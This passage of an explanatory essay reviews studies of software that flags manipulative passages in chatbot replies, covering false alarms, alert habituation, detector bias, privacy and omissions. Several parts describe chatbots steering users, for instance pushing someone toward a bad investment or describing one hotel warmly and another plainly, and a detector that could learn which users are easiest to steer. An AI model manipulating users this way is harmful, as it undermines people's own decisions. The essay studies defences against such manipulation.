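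The Watchdog experiment came closer to showing whether the detector's barking made people reject sound suggestions too. Participants also made choices after some of the neutral replies, and the detector sometimes raised false alarms on those replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues could have compared the groups on these choices, but they report only the choices that followed scripted tactics.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people recognise AI-generated images without making them doubt authentic ones. In an earlier study that it cites, repeated exposure to such advice made people call more images fake. Software that flags manipulative passages may similarly make readers distrust honest writing, because it also gives repeated warnings, and because a worried tone or a quoted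 expert is usually a less definite sign of manipulation than a visual flaw is of a fake image.

### Getting used to alerts

Repetition can also lead people to stop noticing alerts, which psychologists call habituation. Nobody has measured this for flags on AI-written text. Participants used each interface only once, and the Watchdog study took 30 to 40 minutes. The evidence comes from research on computer security warnings, which people heed less as they see more of them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that changing how a warning looks can slow the decline, and that people are more likely to disregard one that interrupts a task. Yet they made the dog bark the same way each time so that users would recognise the signal, which probably also makes it easier to ignore.

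DISARM interrupts people only once, and then the tags stay in the background. Smith and colleagues chose this design after interviewing 12 people who had tried an early version. Some thought repeated warnings would be a burden, and hardly anyone used a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat.

People may also ignore alerts because the alerts are usually wrong, which is reasonable if five out of six are false. Changing the animation would not help with this, but a stricter detector might. Suppose the detector in the earlier example caught only half of the 50 manipulative passages and flagged 1% of the others. It would raise 25 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so more than 70% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 25 manipulative passages instead of 10. The designer has to decide whether false alarms or missed passages are worse, and the answer probably differs between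 a chat about restaurants and one about someone's savings.

### Who does the judging

If people simply obey the flags, the software is persuading them in place of the text it flags. The Watchdog results are compatible with this. People who could dismiss the warnings followed fewer suggestions, but they flagged hardly any more messages than people without warnings and did not report noticing more manipulation. They may have rejected a suggestion because a warning appeared, without working out what was wrong with the suggestion. However, they may also have seen little point in flagging a message that they had just been warned about.

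Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise the danger and describe their own software as "a second layer of persuasion". They cite a study of live fact-checking in which wrong alerts steered people away from accurate information. Their dog asks a question instead of giving a verdict, to leave the decision with the user. Making people write an answer brought no detectable benefit, although it should have encouraged more thought. People could type anything to continue, so some may not have thought about the question.

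DISARM gives a reason for each flag, and readers can examine and reject that reason. Participants argued with the content of the chatbot's replies in 28% of their messages and challenged its motives in under 5%. They showed no resistance in about 40%, but this doesn't mean they ignored the flags, because up to three of the roughly eight messages each person sent came before the first notice.

Flags can also change people's opinion of a chatbot without changing how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in a model's answers about research papers next to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on it for writing did not fall significantly. The study was too small to rule out a modest change in reliance.

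Smith and colleagues also worry that an interface that exposes manipulation may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking. If a chatbot keeps pushing someone towards a bad investment, the best response may be to close the window. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether DISARM would have led them to leave.

### The flagging model's own bias

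A detector makes more errors on some kinds of text than on others. The models in the BAIT test reacted to negative words and named institutions, so software built on them would probably flag reports of wars and epidemics more often than equally sound reports of good news. It would also put careful journalists who name their sources at a disadvantage. Fettach and De Bie cite research in which language models show biases such as anchoring and sensitivity to how a question is framed. But they did not test whether the models flag one political side more than the other, which would be many readers' first objection.

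Whoever runs the software may have interests too. DISARM needs access to the chatbot's plan, which a company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to provide. Watchdog's detector is independent of the chatbot, and outsiders can examine it because anyone can download Llama. But independent software has to read the whole conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that it could learn which users are easiest to steer, since those who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's suggestions. They want the detector to run on the user's device and outside auditors to check it. In the version they tested, the model ran on the researchers' computers, and no outside auditors had checked the detector.

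### When there is no passage to flag

Accurate text can mislead by what it leaves out, and software that flags passages can't flag missing text. Fettach and De Bie included a trigger in their codebook only if annotators could point to the words that expressed it. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes the food supplement article, in which every sentence is true and which misleads by omitting seven studies.

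Some omissions can be detected from the article itself. Three of the nine triggers depend partly on something missing from the article: the good news that would balance the bad, the problems of an idealised past, or the figures that would put one victim's story in proportion. A detector given the whole article could flag an account of a child's death from a disease that does not say how many children the disease kills. It would have to identify that the article needed this number, but it would not need the number itself.

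The hotel choice shows how a flag can help in such a case. The chatbot described one hotel in several warm sentences and the other in a single plain one, so participants could see the imbalance. It left out the ratings and prices, which they could look up in a moment. A flag that prompts people to look for the missing facts can work even if the software cannot identify them.

The food supplement article has no such imbalance. To detect its omission, software would have to find the seven unfavourable studies and judge whether they were as good as the three in the article. That is closer to reviewing the evidence than to highlighting a sentence, and neither DISARM nor Watchdog does it.
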